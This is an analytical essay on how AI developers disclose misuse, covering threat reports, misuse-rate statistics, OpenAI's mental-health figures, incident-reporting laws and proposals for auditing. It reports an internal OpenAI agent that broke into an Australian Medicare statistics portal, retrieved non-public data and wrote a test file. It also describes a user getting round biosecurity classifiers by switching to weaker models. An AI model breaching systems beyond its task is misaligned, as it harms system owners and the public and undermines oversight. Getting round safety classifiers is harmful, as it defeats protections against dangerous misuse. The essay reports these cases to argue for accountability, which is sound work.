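Sometimes a developer withholds information that is already public. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an October report in which OpenAI found nearly 100 articles by seven fake journalists linked to Iran. About a dozen outlets had published them, but OpenAI didn't name any. This spares the editors embarrassment, but the outlets' readers won't learn which articles to distrust, and nobody else can check the count.

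Other organisations can confirm part of a case. Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi attack in one of Anthropic's Russian espionage cases two months before Anthropic did. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was behind it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three US agencies had just accused Chinese companies of copying American models, an accusation Anthropic also makes. That is weaker support, because AI companies share intelligence with the authorities and may have supplied some of the agencies' evidence.

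Anthropic says that none of its cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is the claim that matters most to a safety reviewer, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it. The newer safeguards could be working, but the absence of Fable cases is weak evidence that misuse of Fable is rare, because Fable 5 came out only in June and Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel.

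A developer can also end up judging accusations against itself. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of probably fake accounts that said someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data, and calls the allegations "entirely false". OpenAI may well be right, but the allegations could be true even if the accounts were fake.

### The missing technical detail

Security researchers complained about Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed an operation against about 30 organisations to the Chinese state. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that it gave defenders nothing to act on and contained no *indicators of compromise*, the internet addresses, file names and similar traces that let them check whether the same attacker has been in their systems.

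Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Without them, she wrote, nobody could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones ordinary tools could have done equally well. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes her and the reply from Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team. Klein said the company had shared indicators with firms and laboratories that have agreements with it but didn't want to release them publicly.

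SC Media added that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the attackers, and that two months had passed between detection and disclosure. SC Media accepted that there could be good reasons for the delay, such as warning victims or helping the police.

Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addresses Beaumont's complaint. It lists attackers' internet addresses and domains for several cyber cases, and package names for some of the apps used in a dating fraud. These details help defenders but don't answer Easterly's question. The report relies on Anthropic's own assessment of how much Claude added to an attack's speed, scale and depth, and readers would need to see the conversations to dispute it.

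### Why case studies can't give a rate

Case studies can't establish a rate of misuse, which is the number of violations divided by the amount of use. They don't measure total use, and they cover only some violations, which aren't representative, since Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse".

The numerator also depends on the unit counted. In April 2026, a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps. That is one operation, but it involved at least 25,000 people and about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

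Accounts are also a poor unit for counting misuse. A Russian group building software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. In another case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The largest campaign to copy Claude used more than 3,500 accounts, so counting accounts would make that campaign look four times as big as all the hacking in the dataset.

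Anthropic comes closest to giving a denominator in its biology section. Staff searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The period and the group are clear, so another team could in principle repeat the search. To calculate a rate, readers would also need to know how many accounts staff searched and how many of the projects were worrying.

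Case studies show more clearly how a safeguard fails. In one, a researcher outside the US spent weeks planning work on bird flu with Claude. The classifiers kept the dangerous parts away from the stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. In another, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour without being blocked, because the research was about weakening the virus. A reviewer could use both as test cases without reading anyone else's chats.

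### OpenAI's mental-health figures

OpenAI did publish rates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares into people, using OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
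|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (a broader category that includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |

A similar 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. The figures also cover single weeks. The total for the year would be 1.2 million if the same people were in crisis every week, and many times higher if different people were.

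Stephen, writing for Irish Tech News, quotes OpenAI's warning that conversations showing signs of psychosis or mania are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. If the detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people who appeared to show these signs would be false alarms.

OpenAI also said that the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. It had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts, but Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that the model's scores came from automated tests:

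| Topic | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard, before | After | Fall in answers that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% |

For suicide, these scores show a 61% improvement, while DIGIT reported estimates of 65% from OpenAI and 52% from the experts. All three estimates show that the model improved, but they differ in the size of the improvement.

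Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing in detail how it had found the problematic conversations and for not promising regular updates. OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these figures. Georgetown Law also questioned the clinicians' independence. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* points to a New York Times article by Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI, published the day after the figures came out. Adler wanted OpenAI to compare the figures with those from earlier months and to publish on a regular schedule, as some social media companies do.

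More than a year later, OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated the weekly shares, though it has published other safety estimates. Without a second measurement made the same way, people outside the company can't tell whether fewer users are now in crisis or whether those users get better answers. Privacy doesn't explain why there is no update, since publishing new shares would reveal nothing about any individual.

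Starting in July 2027, SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, will require operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The office will publish the data. Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot is unclear. Like the number of banned accounts, the number of referrals can rise simply because detection improves.

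### What the law requires companies to report

Three laws now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, whether or not they publish anything voluntarily:

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
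| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's list |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
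| Who receives the report | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public gets | No right to see the reports | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | A yearly report |

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and the EU binds its officials to confidentiality. These rules protect victims, trade secrets and police work, but they also prevent journalists from finding out whether a given company has ever filed a report.

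These laws would not cover most of the cases in Anthropic's September report. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Fake dating profiles and propaganda fall far below that threshold. A company could therefore legally claim to have had "no reportable incidents" despite a great deal of misuse.

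### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how long disclosure can take when there is no clear duty to disclose. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

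OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It then waited at least another 29 days, until 10 September, to email the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency noticed the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took nine days in all to inform the prime minister's office. Australians learned of the breach on 24 September.

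According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but the delay still mattered because the portal remained vulnerable to anyone else who found the weakness. The government was responsible for part of the delay, and a named contact on each side would have saved several days.

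OpenAI's public account also omitted a detail from its email to Services Australia, which said that the model had managed to "create and read back a small test file". According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the public account didn't support Albanese's statement that the agent had written files to a government server. People who read only that account might have thought that Albanese was exaggerating.

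Privacy can't explain the delay or the omission, because the agent was working for OpenAI and no user's chat was involved. OpenAI could also have warned the agency without publishing anything. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal measures.

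The American laws probably wouldn't have required a report, because the breach caused no known injury. If California's 15-day limit had applied, it would have run out by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. The limit wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, because it starts at discovery. A law should also set how often a company must search its logs, because a company that seldom searches them will find little to report. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

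### Checking the reports without publishing the files

A regulator could read the confidential file behind each published case, including the flagged conversations, the evidence about who was responsible and the dates. It could publish a short result, such as "38 of 40 case studies matched the files." It would also know how many cases the developer had left out. The regulator doesn't usually need to know who the suspects are, so the developer could replace their names with codes. This precaution matters because governments have their own interests in these cases, several of which concern work for state intelligence services.

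Reviewers could also sample closed cases on the developer's premises. The sample should include cases that staff dismissed as well as bans, because a reviewer who sees only bans can't find the offenders staff let go. Suppose a developer closes 2,000 cases a year without action, and a reviewer rereads 200 of them at random and disagrees with 10. The share of wrong dismissals is probably between 2.4% and 9%, or about 50 to 180 cases a year. A similar sample of bans would show how often the developer punishes innocent users, who currently depend on the company to correct its own mistakes. Neither sample would include misuse that nobody flagged.

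Victims and other companies have their own records, which the developer can't edit. Reviewers could use Services Australia's server logs to find out when OpenAI's agent broke in and whether it left a file, without anyone reading a chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders increasingly use several companies' models, so two developers may each have records of only part of the same case.

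Records from other platforms could give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose social media companies find 50 propaganda networks without help from the AI developer. A program on the developer's server searches the developer's logs for the networks' posts and finds that the developer's model wrote posts for 20 of the networks. If the developer had already flagged 8 of those 20, its recall for such networks is about 40%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

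The estimate would be too high if the developer found some of the eight through tips from the same platforms. This is likely, since these companies share intelligence. The estimate would be too low if the developer stopped many networks before they posted anything. The program would also have to run before the developer deletes the conversations.
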